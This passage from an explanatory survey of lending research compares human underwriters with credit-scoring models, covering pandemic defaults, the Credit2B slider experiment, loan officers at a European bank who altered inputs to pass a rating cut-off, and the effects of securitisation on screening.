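In the July draft, which covers the first months of the pandemic, Khoei found no significant change in loan size, loan-to-value ratio or interest rate. Those were the months of mass layoffs, when underwriters who were following events should have been most cautious. If automated loans were already doing worse then, smaller manual loans can't have been the main reason for the difference.

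Interest rates on automated loans also rose relative to manual ones, and Khoei suggests that lenders were charging for the risk that their models were wrong. She acknowledges that the higher rates may themselves have caused some of the defaults. The rise in rates also suggests that lenders were still intervening in automated lending. Someone who doubted the model could change the price of every automated loan at once without reading any applications.

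### Retraining, tightening and hiring

The case for keeping underwriters is weaker if lenders can correct a model quickly. In a longer follow-up, Khoei found that the gap in defaults narrowed again within three years, which she attributes to models trained on newer data. Retraining is slow because a lender must first wait to see who repays. She also claims that major changes to underwriting rules typically need approval from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, but gives no source.

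A lender can act without retraining its model, by raising the cut-off for approval or refusing its riskiest grades. According to Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein (2023), in *Did Fintech Loans Default More During the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, LendingClub, a large online lender, tightened its underwriting in 2020, raised interest rates on new loans and made none in its three lowest grades. People used their judgement to change the rule for all applicants, not to decide individual cases.

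Jagtiani and colleagues also found that the grades LendingClub gave borrowers between 2014 and 2019 still predicted default well during the pandemic, and better than traditional measures of credit risk. A shock can make all borrowers riskier, or all of them safer, without much changing their order of risk. The model then still ranks them correctly, and the lender only needs to move the cut-off. But the study compared the grades with other risk measures, not with underwriters, and LendingClub had chosen all the borrowers before the pandemic.

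Hiring more underwriters is harder. Khoei notes that new underwriters need time to develop judgement, and that even experienced ones have to learn a lender's policies and get to know its dealers. She reports that mixed lenders moved only 2.6 per cent of their loans from software to underwriters during the pandemic, and attributes the small shift to a shortage of underwriters.

Her table seems to show the opposite. As she labels it, the share of automated loans fell by 2.6 percentage points at fully automated lenders relative to mixed ones. But she says the fully automated lenders had no underwriters to take over, so it is more likely that mixed lenders automated slightly more. Her averages for Nissan and Volkswagen support this, with software underwriting about 28 per cent of loans near the cut-offs before the pandemic and about 41 per cent afterwards.

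Staffing is still a problem, because a lender that wants underwriters in a crisis has to employ them beforehand, and in calm years they may lend less profitably than software. Whether they are worth employing depends on how much they save the lender in a crisis, and these estimates are too uncertain to settle that.

### Lenders that stopped lending

Some lenders with no underwriters to fall back on withdrew from the market. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025), in *Models behaving badly*, studied a US platform that connects small businesses with online lenders. In March 2020, applications rose to more than double their earlier level, and the applicants' credit quality improved. Yet by the end of the month, the number of loan offers had fallen to less than a tenth of its peak.

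The lenders had barely changed the terms they offered to businesses threatened by the pandemic, and had not shifted towards applicants with better scores. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the lenders kept using their existing models until they realised the models no longer worked, and then stopped lending. Banks, which also use soft information and know many of their borrowers, continued to lend.

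The same economists had earlier explained the collapse differently. In *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2021, revised November 2022), Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz argued that the lenders had mainly run short of money. Banks have deposits, but online lenders depend on credit lines and on investors who buy their loans, and both can disappear in a crisis. A typical lender kept lending at its February level and then suddenly stopped, and lenders with the riskiest loans tended to stop first.

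The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from applications that went to several lenders. Normally, a lender that accepts risky customers is more likely to make an offer than a cautious one. In March 2020, cautious lenders continued to make offers to applicants whom the less cautious lenders turned down. A shortage of money at the less cautious lenders can explain this more easily than doubts about an applicant, because every lender was looking at the same business.

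Both explanations may be partly right, since a lender that no longer trusts its model will also struggle to persuade investors to buy its loans. In either case, many of the businesses that lost out would have been funded a month earlier. Ben-David and colleagues found that an applicant's chance of an offer on the platform fell from 48 to 14 per cent during March, after adjusting for differences between applicants. A study of defaults would miss this harm because it covers only businesses that received loans.

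## Letting lenders adjust the machine's credit line: the slider experiment

A lender that doubts its model can keep it and let staff adjust its recommendations. The African bank did this, but it allowed overrides at every scoring branch, so Gietzen could not compare branches with and without them. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, gave about half of 428 lenders, chosen at random, an easy way to adjust a machine's recommendations and compared their loan outcomes with those of the rest. The detailed figures below come from the October 2019 version, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), *Machine + Man*.

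### Trade credit and the recommended line

The companies were suppliers that let customers pay for goods after delivery, which is called trade credit. These loans carried no interest, so a supplier mainly had to decide how much each customer could owe.

All the suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a platform that collects their monthly records of who owes what. It adds data from credit bureaus, company accounts and other sources, and a neural network then predicts whether each customer will pay on time. Each customer gets a score from 0 to 100, which is the same for every supplier. Credit2B also recommends a credit line, the most a customer should owe a supplier. It calculates how much the supplier could lend that customer if the score were perfect, then reduces the amount according to the actual score. If the reduction were proportional, a customer who could borrow $100,000 with a perfect score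 would get a line of $70,000 with a score of 70.

Some suppliers made their staff follow the recommendation strictly. Others allowed small departures, or larger ones with a senior manager's approval. Many required a Credit2B report on file before anyone could approve a loan. Before the experiment, 14 per cent of lenders answered a survey, in which users rated the scores 7.2 out of 10 on average. One user said that rapport with certain clients made them more comfortable lending than the score did.

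### What the slider changed

At the end of November 2018, the chosen suppliers got a slider on each customer's page. It started at the recommended credit line, and users could move it left for a more conservative line or right for a more aggressive one. An email, a webinar and a banner told them to use it when they had private information about a customer. The other suppliers saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment.

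The slider changed the credit line in the report itself. This meant an employee who wanted to lend more could do so with paperwork that matched the decision.

Credit2B did not save the slider's movements, so Costello and colleagues inferred them from what customers owed. They measured how far each customer's debt was above or below the recommended line, as a percentage of the line. This gap already averaged about 51 per cent before the slider was introduced, which means many suppliers had not been following the recommendations closely.

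The gap then grew by 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. The paper gives this as 18 per cent, but the gap is already measured as a percentage of the credit line. On a $100,000 line, the average gap would grow from about $51,000 to $69,000. When the researchers compared suppliers lending to the same customer in the same month, the effect was 13 percentage points.

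Increases in credit were much larger than cuts, partly because a supplier can't cut a line by more than 100 per cent. Suppliers with the slider also shifted money towards customers with lower scores. Costello and colleagues found no change in total lending and concluded that suppliers had only redistributed it. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about 30 per cent to a rise of about a third, so total lending could have changed a lot.

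### How the researchers judged the adjustments

If the adjustments contained useful information, suppliers should have lent more to customers who were about to pay better and less to those about to pay worse. Costello and colleagues held each supplier's mix of loans fixed as of December 2018, then followed those customers through January and February.

Suppose a bakery owes a supplier $60,000, a café owes it $40,000, and 10 per cent of each debt is late in December. By February, 5 per cent of the bakery's debt and 15 per cent of the café's is late. The overall late share, weighted by the December loans, is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9 per cent, an improvement of one percentage point. If the supplier had lent the two equal amounts, the share would have stayed at 10 per cent.

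The main measure was the share of debt that had been on time one month and was up to 30 days late the next. The paper calls this default, although many of these customers would soon pay. The researchers also looked at debts sent to collection agencies and at two credit scores, one from Credit2B and one from the credit bureau Experian. They preferred Experian's because a supplier's lending might affect the Credit2B score directly.

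Suppliers with the slider did better on all these measures. Their late share fell by 13 points more than the other group's (again reading the paper's "13%" as percentage points), and their average Experian score rose by 2.8 points more. Their share of debts in collection fell by 0.6 percentage points more, about equal to these suppliers' starting rate. An effect that large after two months is hard to believe.

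Measuring improvement from December is also a problem, because suppliers with the slider had just moved money towards customers with low scores. Customers who look bad one month often look better the next, since a bad month is partly bad luck. These portfolios could therefore have improved more even if the suppliers had known nothing useful about the customers. Comparing how much debt was late in each group, rather than how much that figure had changed since December, would help to rule this out.

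### Which customers people judged better

The benefit was concentrated among unlisted companies, whose financial statements are often unavailable. The researchers also searched Facebook, LinkedIn and Twitter by hand to see which of these customers had profiles. The table shows how much more each measure changed for suppliers with the slider than for those without it.

| Customers | Share of debt becoming late (percentage points) | Experian score (points) |
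|---|---|---|
| All | −13.0* | +2.8* |
| Public companies | −1.3 | +0.4 |
| Private companies | −16.2* | +3.2* |
| Private, with social media | −4.5 | +1.0 |
| Private, without social media | −17.8* | +3.9* |
| Customers with few suppliers | −5.1 | +0.5 |
| Customers with many suppliers | +24.9 | −0.8 |

*Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

The 2019 abstract seems to contradict these results, reporting that the control group did just as well with borrowers "traditionally classified as opaque", meaning those about whom outsiders can learn little. In the body of the paper, the slider helped most with very opaque firms. Economists have traditionally classified all private firms as opaque, and the abstract is referring to those with social-media accounts, for which the slider made no clear difference. The published abstract states more clearly that the effects were more pronounced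 when borrowers had no such accounts.

Firms without social-media accounts made up about 11 per cent of the private-company records in the analysis of credit-line adjustments. Costello and colleagues infer that the model was already using new kinds of public information about firms with accounts, leaving people less to add. But firms with no online presence may also be smaller and have fewer suppliers reporting on them, so the model may have had less data of every kind about them. A better test would remove the social-media data from the model and see whether people's adjustments became more useful. Costello knew the model's inputs but had signed an agreement not to disclose them. She also sat on the company's advisory board.

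Suppliers compete over customers that have many suppliers, and for these customers the slider seems to have made late payment worse. But the 24.9-point increase is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the fall in Experian scores is not significant. The figures are also inconsistent. Every customer has either few suppliers or many, so the overall change in late payment should lie between the two groups' changes, −5.1 and +24.9, but it is −13.0. The Experian scores have the same problem. The paper does not explain this, so the result for competitive customers is much less secure than the one for opaque firms.

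According to the published abstract, the slider's effects were more pronounced in competitive markets. This could refer to credit risk, sales or both, as the abstract does not specifically mention worse credit risk in those markets.

### Taking more risk to make a sale

A rise in late payment does not necessarily mean that a supplier made a mistake. Credit2B's model predicts whether a customer will pay on time, but a supplier also wants to sell goods, and a higher credit line lets a customer buy more.

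For example, a paint wholesaler makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. The recommended credit line for one shop is $50,000, and at that level the shop has a 2 per cent chance of failing and paying nothing. The wholesaler gains $10,000 if the shop pays and loses the $40,000 that the goods cost if it doesn't, for an expected profit of $9,000. A manager raises the line to $80,000, and the chance of failure rises to 5 per cent because the larger debt is harder for the shop to repay. The possible gain is now $16,000 and the possible loss $64,000, so the expected profit is 0.95 × $16,000 − 0.05 × $64,000 = $12,000.

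The manager's decision more than doubles the chance of default, but it is still the right one for profit and would remain so until that chance reached 8.75 per cent. Beyond that point the manager would be making sales at a loss, as the subprime lender's underwriters may have done when they bid too low for risky loans.

Costello and colleagues found that orders rose, and they suggest that the suppliers were balancing risk against future sales. The paper reports a 68 per cent rise, but the 0.68 is on a logarithmic scale, so orders roughly doubled relative to the other group. The margin of error runs from a rise of 4 per cent to almost a fourfold increase. The researchers had only total orders for each supplier, so they could not check whether the new orders came from the customers who had received extra credit. Nor did they observe how the staff were paid, and someone on a sales commission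 might have made the same adjustments even if they lost the supplier money.

### New discretion or a reminder

Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, doubts that the slider worked by letting people use what they knew about long-standing customers. Credit lines changed nearly three times as much for new customers as for old ones, and the change appeared larger for public companies than for private ones. If staff were using soft information gathered over the years, both patterns should have been reversed.

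To explain the result for new customers, Costello and colleagues report that suppliers said they investigate a customer most thoroughly at the start, when the model has few past transactions to learn from. The result for public companies is weak evidence either way, since it rests on only 1,661 records and is not statistically significant.

Sutherland suggests that the slider, emails and webinar together reminded staff that they were already free to depart from the model's recommendations. This is plausible, since both groups had been doing so before the experiment. If so, the slider encouraged staff to reconsider recommended credit lines they would normally have accepted. The experiment would then measure the effect of prompting people to use more discretion, and would provide little evidence about what would happen if a lender took all of it away.

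Other records give some support to the idea that staff had information that was missing from the model. Suppliers had commented at least once on 18 per cent of the customers whose credit differed most from the recommendation, compared with 6 per cent of the rest. One comment reads, "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer." If the rumour is true, the loss could be as decisive as the closure of Daniel's plant.

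### A Chinese lender that brought people back

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, used profit as the measure in their study of a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. The lender relied on underwriters until 2020, then automated every decision, and brought people back in mid-2023. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24 per cent, so it could no longer charge enough to cover the highest risks. Competition was also pushing it to lend to a broader range of businesses, for which it expected soft information to matter more.

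The AI system, which draws on more than 20,000 variables, now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company assigns the case at random to an underwriter, who meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes, makes the final decision and must write down the reasons.

For loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the actual profit with their estimate of what the company would have earned on the AI's terms, and divided the difference by the amount lent. On average, the underwriters added to profit, mostly by changing the size of the loan. But the standard deviation of their contribution was about 6 per cent of the amount lent, or around 6,000 yuan on 100,000 yuan of lending.

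The researchers then looked for circumstances in which the underwriters did better or worse. They report the effects as fractions of that standard deviation, and the table converts them into money.

| Circumstance | How the researchers detected it | Effect on profit per 100,000 yuan lent |
|---|---|---|
| Use of soft information | Longer written comments, or comments on business prospects, family support, referrals, lawsuits or odd cash flows | +210 to +450 yuan |
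| Conflicts of interest and weak monitoring | Shared home town with the borrower, remote sales staff, or falling behind colleagues in loans approved | −580 to −970 yuan |
| Distrust of the AI, or tiredness | Complex cases, requests for data the AI had already used, busy hours, or days around holidays | −230 to −1,430 yuan |

The benefits of soft information are modest, and a tired or conflicted underwriter can easily lose more than it adds. Some of the labels are also debatable. Chen and colleagues treat poor results on complex cases as a sign that underwriters distrust the AI, but the car-loan experiment by Jansen and colleagues suggests that people may struggle to combine many facts. The tiredness result has independent support. In *Making Sense of Soft Information*, Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018) found that using soft information at a large US credit union led to worse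 loans when loan officers were busy, before weekends and around national holidays.

To estimate the profit on the AI's terms, Chen and colleagues had to assume how the same borrower would have behaved with a different loan. Their sample also excludes applicants the underwriters refused, so the results don't count any profit the underwriters lost by turning down good applicants.

From July 2024, the subprime car lender explicitly assessed its underwriters on the quality of the loans they approved, including defaults over the previous 12 months, as well as the quantity. Soft information then added more value and conflicts of interest did less damage, which is some evidence that the lender could have got more from its underwriters by changing their incentives. But the harm from distrust and tiredness grew. The new policy also applied to everyone at once, so other changes in the second half of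 the year may have contributed to these results.

### When a second opinion helps

*Second Opinions*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies the same question using a feature of LendingClub's system. The platform randomly selected some borrowers for verification, which gave a person the chance to review the rate the algorithm had set. The paper compares borrowers whose recorded credit profiles were identical.

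Verified borrowers paid significantly higher rates. The size of the human adjustment helped to predict who would later default, even after allowing for the algorithm's prediction, so the increase was not just a uniform surcharge. Higher rates can themselves cause defaults, but the researchers attribute the pattern to better screening. They also think some reviewers raised rates out of caution, because they were unsure about the algorithm or worried about their own position. A reviewer can therefore add useful information about risk while charging some safe borrowers too much. The subprime lender's underwriters, by contrast, charged too little.

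Knowing when to disagree with an algorithm may matter more than how often a reviewer does so. *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment published in *Management Science*, varied whether people assessing loans could see an algorithm's main reasons for its recommendation. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, the researcher Tian Lu explains that seeing the reasons hardly changed how often people disagreed, but made their disagreements more accurate. They were better at spotting cases where the algorithm's reasons did not fit together. Lenders rejected fewer good applicants and did not approve significantly more people who went on to default.

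The algorithm was already very accurate, so nearly all the improvement came from a small number of cases, and people made the results worse when they disagreed with it too often. This closely fits Meehl's broken-leg argument. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report a related experiment at a large Asian microloan company, where people made better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations.

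### How much of an adjustment is judgement

A person who departs from a score may be using knowledge that no model has, or applying a habit that a model could easily learn. *Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) examined this at a large US bank where managers could adjust the risk ratings from a scorecard. A simple model could reproduce most of the managers' adjustments.

This suggests that much of what the managers did was routine. If they nearly always marked down restaurants with falling sales, the bank could put that rule into the scorecard and save their time. But the model's inputs included soft information from the loan reviews as well as financial figures. If a manager judged that a company was badly run, and the model predicted a lower rating from that opinion, the model had copied only the last step, and someone would still have to visit the company to make the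 judgement.

A model can reproduce most of a manager's adjustments and still miss the valuable ones. Suppose a manager makes 100 adjustments, of which 90 follow a habit and don't affect losses. The other 10 respond to unusual facts and prevent two large defaults. A model that copied only the 90 would look very successful, but the bank would lose all the benefit of the manager's adjustments.

A better test is to separate the part of a decision that recorded facts can explain from the rest, and see which part predicts repayment. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) did this with more than 30,000 loans from a Chinese small-business lender. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, a machine-learning model used hard information better than the loan officers did, because the officers considered fewer facts and gave too much weight to the most striking ones.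 That is a reason to leave the recorded facts to the model, but a loan officer's phone calls may still be useful. Wang (2014) concluded that the loan officers he studied added value despite their biases, even alongside an automated model with extensive hard information and repayment data.

In the slider experiment, different suppliers often adjusted the same customer's credit by very different amounts in the same month. The spread was more than three times the average adjustment. Costello and colleagues take this as a sign that suppliers were using private information, since they would have reacted similarly to public news. But guesswork would produce the same spread. To distinguish private information from guesswork, the researchers could check whether the suppliers that raised a customer's credit had fewer late payments from that customer than the suppliers that cut it.

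## When the score is final and staff change the inputs: a European bank

The suppliers with sliders could openly depart from a machine's recommendation. At a large European bank, the software refused a consumer loan if the applicant's rating missed the cut-off, and the loan officer could not override it. But the officer, who had typed in the applicant's details, could change them and ask for a new rating. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied how often officers did this and how the resulting loans turned out.

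### Five ratings in thirteen minutes

The bank rated applicants from 1, the best, to 24, the worst. Until the end of 2008 it accepted ratings of 14 or better. On 1 January 2009, worried about the European economy, it tightened the cut-off to 11.

The rating combined five scores. Four covered the applicant's credit-bureau record, personal details such as age and sex, account activity, and earlier loans with the bank. The fifth, the financial score, used income, costs, assets and liabilities, which an officer could change fairly easily.

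On the afternoon of 4 May 2009, an officer entered an application for a loan of EUR 4,000. The customer's recorded assets stayed at EUR 1,800 and monthly costs at EUR 1,080, but the other figures changed.

| Time | Liabilities (EUR) | Monthly income (EUR) | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 | 23,000 | 1,900 | 12 | Software refuses |
| 4:14:28 | 23,000 | 1,950 | 12 | Software refuses |
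| 4:15:00 | 10,000 | 1,950 | 11 | Passes, but the officer rejects it |
| 4:15:31 | 19,000 | 1,950 | 12 | Software refuses |
| 4:16:23 | 10,000 | 1,950 | 11 | Officer accepts |

The liabilities mattered much more than the income because both main ratios in the financial score divide by liabilities. The first divides assets by liabilities, and the second divides monthly income minus costs by liabilities. The extra EUR 50 of income raised the second ratio only from 3.6 to 3.8 per cent. Cutting the liabilities to EUR 10,000 then raised it to 8.7 per cent and raised the first ratio from 7.8 to 18 per cent.

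Berg and colleagues consider this a particularly striking case of manipulation. An officer who had just learned that the customer really owed EUR 10,000 would have had no reason to try EUR 19,000 half a minute later and then return to 10,000. Perhaps the officer was looking for the smallest understatement that would pass. The bank's official record kept only the last line, which shows a customer who owed EUR 10,000 and met the cut-off.

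### A log the officers did not know about

The bank's official systems deleted every rating except the last. One risk-management system kept them all, but few officers knew this and the bank had rarely used the data. The researchers obtained that system's records of 442,255 requests for a rating, which they call scoring trials. The trials covered 242,011 applications between May 2008 and June 2010, from 5,634 loan officers at more than 1,000 branches. Most applications needed only one trial, but the average was 1.83 and the highest was 69.

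The officers had good reasons to keep trying. On top of their salary, they could earn a bonus of up to a quarter of it. The bonus depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid, and another department took over each loan after the officer made it. The fee for a successful application was about 20 times the extra fee for a rating one step better, so officers gained far more from moving an applicant across the cut-off than from any other one-step improvement. Managers also ranked the officers at least once a week. When the bank tightened its cut-off, it left the officers' targets unchanged, although fewer customers could now qualify.

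In a model by Inderst, an economist at the University of Frankfurt, a bank that relies on credit scoring can pay its officers generously for volume without lowering the quality of its approvals, but only if the officers can't change what goes into the score.

### More trials just beyond the cut-off

Typing errors should be about as common among applicants rated 14 as among those rated 15, so if officers were only fixing errors as they noticed them, the number of trials should not jump between the two ratings. The table shows the average number of trials by an application's first rating. Bold figures mark ratings that missed the cut-off.

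| First rating | Until the end of 2008 (cut-off 14) | From January 2009 (cut-off 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | **2.76** |
| 13 | 2.04 | **2.68** |
| 14 | 2.09 | **2.58** |
| 15 | **3.23** | **2.73** |
| 16 | **2.96** | **2.64** |

The jump came between ratings 14 and 15 in 2008 and between 11 and 12 in 2009. An applicant rated 12 had the same estimated risk in both years, but officers ran more trials for such applicants once that rating meant refusal. They ran fewer for applicants rated 15, who were now four steps from the cut-off instead of one. After adjusting for the customer, the loan and the officer, Berg and colleagues found that missing the cut-off on the first trial led to roughly a third more trials.

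The bank's new cut-off therefore changed what officers did, much as the 125 per cent loan-to-value limit changed the bids of the subprime lender's underwriters. But a conscientious officer might also recheck the figures after a refusal, so we can't tell from the number of trials whether the new figures were false.

### Correction or manipulation

To find out whether staff were making honest corrections or manipulating the inputs, Berg and colleagues looked at defaults in the first 12 months. They reasoned that honest corrections should have no systematic effect on defaults, while manipulation should increase them. Among borrowers with the same final rating, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of trials (1.63 more trials) was associated with a default rate 10 to 15 per cent higher. (Their detailed results give 12 to 16 per cent.) About 25 in 1,000 loans defaulted, so this relative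 increase means three or four more defaults per 1,000.

The average hides a much larger difference at the cut-off itself, as the 12-month default rates in this table show.

| Final rating | One or two trials | More than two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 14, until the end of 2008 (the cut-off) | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| 11, until the end of 2008 | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| 11, from January 2009 (the cut-off) | 7.8% | 10.1% |
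| 10, from January 2009 | 3.9% | 4.3% |

Only the two gaps at the cut-off are statistically significant. Repeated trials on a loan rated 11 became a clear warning sign once 11 was the worst rating the bank would accept. The gaps may understate the problem. An officer who guesses well needs only one change to get a loan through, so some manipulated loans are probably in the column for one or two trials.

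Defaults alone don't prove dishonesty, however. If officers checked only refused applications, and looked only for mistakes that hurt the customer, they would add forgotten income but miss forgotten debts. The loans approved this way would tend to be riskier than their ratings indicated, even if every correction was true.

Other findings make this innocent explanation less likely. If staff were correcting errors, the final rating should predict default better than the first one. Berg and colleagues report that the first rating predicted default and the later change did not, although they don't publish the detailed figures. Loans also defaulted more often when the trials followed each other quickly, which left little time to check anything with the customer. The difference was small, with about 0.2 percentage points more defaults when trials were ten times as fast.

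Loans also defaulted more often when staff had reduced the recorded liabilities or costs, but not when they had increased the recorded income or assets. An officer needs documents to add income or assets but can reduce liabilities by leaving out a debt. The bank checked the paperwork for a random sample of loans after making them, but documents such as salary certificates don't show whether a debt was left out.

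The working paper suggests that officers manipulated more after a few months of poor sales, but its figures support this only in comparisons between officers. The link almost disappeared when the researchers compared each officer with his or her own record at other times. The later journal version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), reports that manipulation was widespread and that low-performing officers did more of it towards the end of the year. It estimates that these incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points, so a bank that would have earned EUR 10 on every EUR 100 of its owners' capital would earn EUR 8.50. Because the rating also set the interest rate, a manipulated loan could be both more likely to default and priced too low for its risk.

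### How much discretion was left

The cut-off still stopped most of the applications that initially missed it. According to the paper's tables, about 35,400 applications missed it on the first trial, and 15.8 per cent of these, or about 5,600, met it on the last. They made up less than 3 per cent of all applications that eventually passed. Some of them will have passed because of honest corrections.

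But the log doesn't show whether an officer entered a flattering figure the first time. Berg and colleagues found that loans from officers who had recently run many trials defaulted more often, and suggest that officers learn from experience how to reach the rating they want in fewer attempts. If many officers had entered flattering figures on the first trial, first ratings would bunch on the passing side of the cut-off. They found no such bunching, but their test was too imprecise to rule out a moderate amount.

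Officers could also reject an application that met the cut-off, as one briefly did with the EUR 4,000 loan. About 87 per cent of applications met the cut-off on the last trial, but the bank made an offer on only 70 per cent. Some of the other customers may have changed their minds.

### Savings banks that recorded their overrides

Steffen, Puri and Rocholl (2012), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions*, studied savings banks where loan officers could openly override the score and the bank recorded the override. They found that overrides were widespread and economically significant.

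Officers used this discretion mostly for existing customers of medium credit quality. They relied mainly on soft information for customers with no credit history, such as young people, and mainly on hard information, such as heavy use of a credit line, for customers with one.

Steffen and colleagues found no evidence that the loans approved this way performed differently from the others. This favours the officers, because the score had marked these applicants as too risky. If the score had been right, they should have defaulted more often, as the loans with repeated trials did at the European bank. The African bank's approved red-light loans also became late more often than its green ones.

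The evidence doesn't establish that the savings banks' openness caused the difference. They may have had different customers, weaker pay incentives or stricter cut-offs, and a study can also find no difference because too few borrowers defaulted. The clearer advantage of an open override is that the bank can check it later.

Ruth, the invented applicant, missed a payment while in hospital. At a savings bank, an officer who believed her could approve her and record an exception, and the bank could later see how such exceptions turned out. At the European bank, the same officer could help her only by entering something false, perhaps by leaving out one of her debts. Her file would then look the same as one in which an officer left out a debt to earn a fee. If she defaulted, her case would also push the bank's next model towards overestimating the risk of lending to people with few debts.

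Having a second person approve the officer's figures is only a partial solution. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, found that loan officers inflated the credit ratings they proposed for small businesses when those ratings needed approval. The credit officers who reviewed the ratings expected this and partly reversed the inflation. An officer who reports honestly to such a reviewer may have the rating marked down, which is a reason to start inflating too.

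### Facts that lenders stopped collecting

A score can also become misleading even when every figure in it is true. In the early 2000s, US mortgage lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors (securitisation). The investors saw some facts about each borrower, such as the credit score, but not everything a lender could find out. University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives job security and upcoming large expenses as examples of what personal contact can reveal.

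A lender has a reason to ask about such things if it keeps the loan, but gains little from asking if it sells the loan, because the buyer pays according to the reported facts. In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied how this affected default models, using securitised subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006.

An invented example shows the mechanism. A hundred applicants look identical in the reported data. Eighty have secure jobs, and 5 per cent of them would default. Twenty have insecure jobs, and 30 per cent of them would default. A lender that asks about jobs turns the twenty away, so its records show a default rate of 5 per cent for applicants with this profile. The lender then starts to sell its loans, stops asking about jobs, and lends to all hundred. Now 4 borrowers with secure jobs and 6 with insecure ones default. The default rate has doubled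 to 10 per cent with no change in the reported data, and a model trained on the old loans still predicts 5 per cent.

The model had depended on human judgement that was not part of it. Its data included only people whom a lender had already questioned, so the low default rate was partly due to the lender. Economists describe this kind of failure as an example of the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's warning that patterns in past data may no longer hold when people's incentives change.

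Rajan and colleagues found that lenders increasingly set interest rates using only the facts they reported to investors, ignoring other information relevant to repayment. Interest rates therefore became worse predictors of default. A model built on loans from a period with little securitisation later predicted too few defaults, particularly among borrowers for whom soft information was most valuable.

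The fall in US house prices from 2006 could also explain the extra defaults, but it less easily explains the change in interest rates, which lenders set when they made the loans. An experiment at one bank also points to incentives. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014), a bank began paying some of its loan officers for the volume they lent. They made 31 per cent more loans, the average loan grew by 15 per cent, and they gave more weight to hard information. The recorded characteristics of approved borrowers did not change, but the default rate rose by 24 per cent and the bank's default model lost its predictive power.

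Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers had overlooked unfavourable soft information. Unlike the officers at the European bank, these officers could raise their pay without falsifying anything, by giving less attention to bad news that the form had no place for.

### Less checking above 620

A cut-off can also affect how carefully lenders investigate, as a FICO score of 620 did in the US mortgage market. According to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released research in the 1990s showing that about half of defaults involved borrowers below that score. The industry came to treat an applicant with 621 far more favourably than one with 619, and the number of mortgages jumped at 620.

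Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues used this jump to study subprime loans in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010). Investors were more willing to buy loans just above 620, so a lender could expect to pass on the risk. Borrowers just above the line defaulted more often than those just below, despite their slightly better scores, and Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had screened them less carefully. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig traced the laxer screening to subprime loans with little documentation and to facts that lenders did not report to investors. Rajan and colleagues found that lenders ignored the same kind of unreported information when they set interest rates.

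Bubb and Kaufman (2011) dispute that securitisation was the cause, arguing that neither the data nor the history of the 620 rule fits this explanation. They think lenders had adopted 620 as a screening rule of their own. Among loans that met Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards, defaults jumped at 620 but the share of loans that lenders sold did not. Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis wrongly mixed loans sold to those two companies with loans sold to private investors, and that the rule applied only to loans with little documentation.

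The disagreement matters more for regulating securitisation than for understanding cut-offs, because on either account lenders checked less carefully once an applicant had reached 620. The score was meant to summarise a borrower's risk, but reaching 620 also reduced the chance that anyone would discover a risk the score did not reflect.

### Where the discretion went

A fixed rule removes some discretion. The European bank's officers could no longer openly make exceptions, and most first refusals stood. But the bank still relied on them to decide what counted as a customer's debts, and the mortgage lenders still decided how much to find out about a borrower. Those choices affected who got a loan but did not appear in the records that banks and investors normally used. Schauer's view of rules as a way to allocate power helps explain the mistake. The bank had given the decision to whoever set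 the cut-off, but people who control the facts used in a rule keep part of that power.

Berg and colleagues conclude that banks must either correct their pay incentives or have reliable ways to catch staff who misreport information. The European bank already had the data for the second option. It could have checked every loan that narrowly passed the cut-off after several trials, starting with those where the recorded debts had fallen.

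This check would probably work less well once officers knew about it. They could calculate the figure they needed on paper and enter it on the first trial, leaving no suspicious sequence. A bonus that also depended on repayment would be harder to evade, since an officer who left out a debt would share in the loss if the borrower defaulted. But it would not give an officer an honest way to help someone like Ruth. For that, the bank would need to allow overrides and record them.

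## People who are told the scoring rule: the Kenyan phone experiment

At the European bank, staff changed the figures that went into a score. Applicants can change them too, without falsifying anything, if they know what the score measures. If a lender's software favours people who make many phone calls, an applicant can make more calls. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, studied this with an app that paid people in Kenya according to how they used their phones. They told some participants the exact formula and tested a scoring rule designed to account for how people would react to it.

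### An app that paid for phone use

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that calculate a credit score from how they use their phones. According to a 2018 estimate, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults owed money on such a loan. Some people already game these scores. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, worked out its rules, and taken $30,000 in a day.

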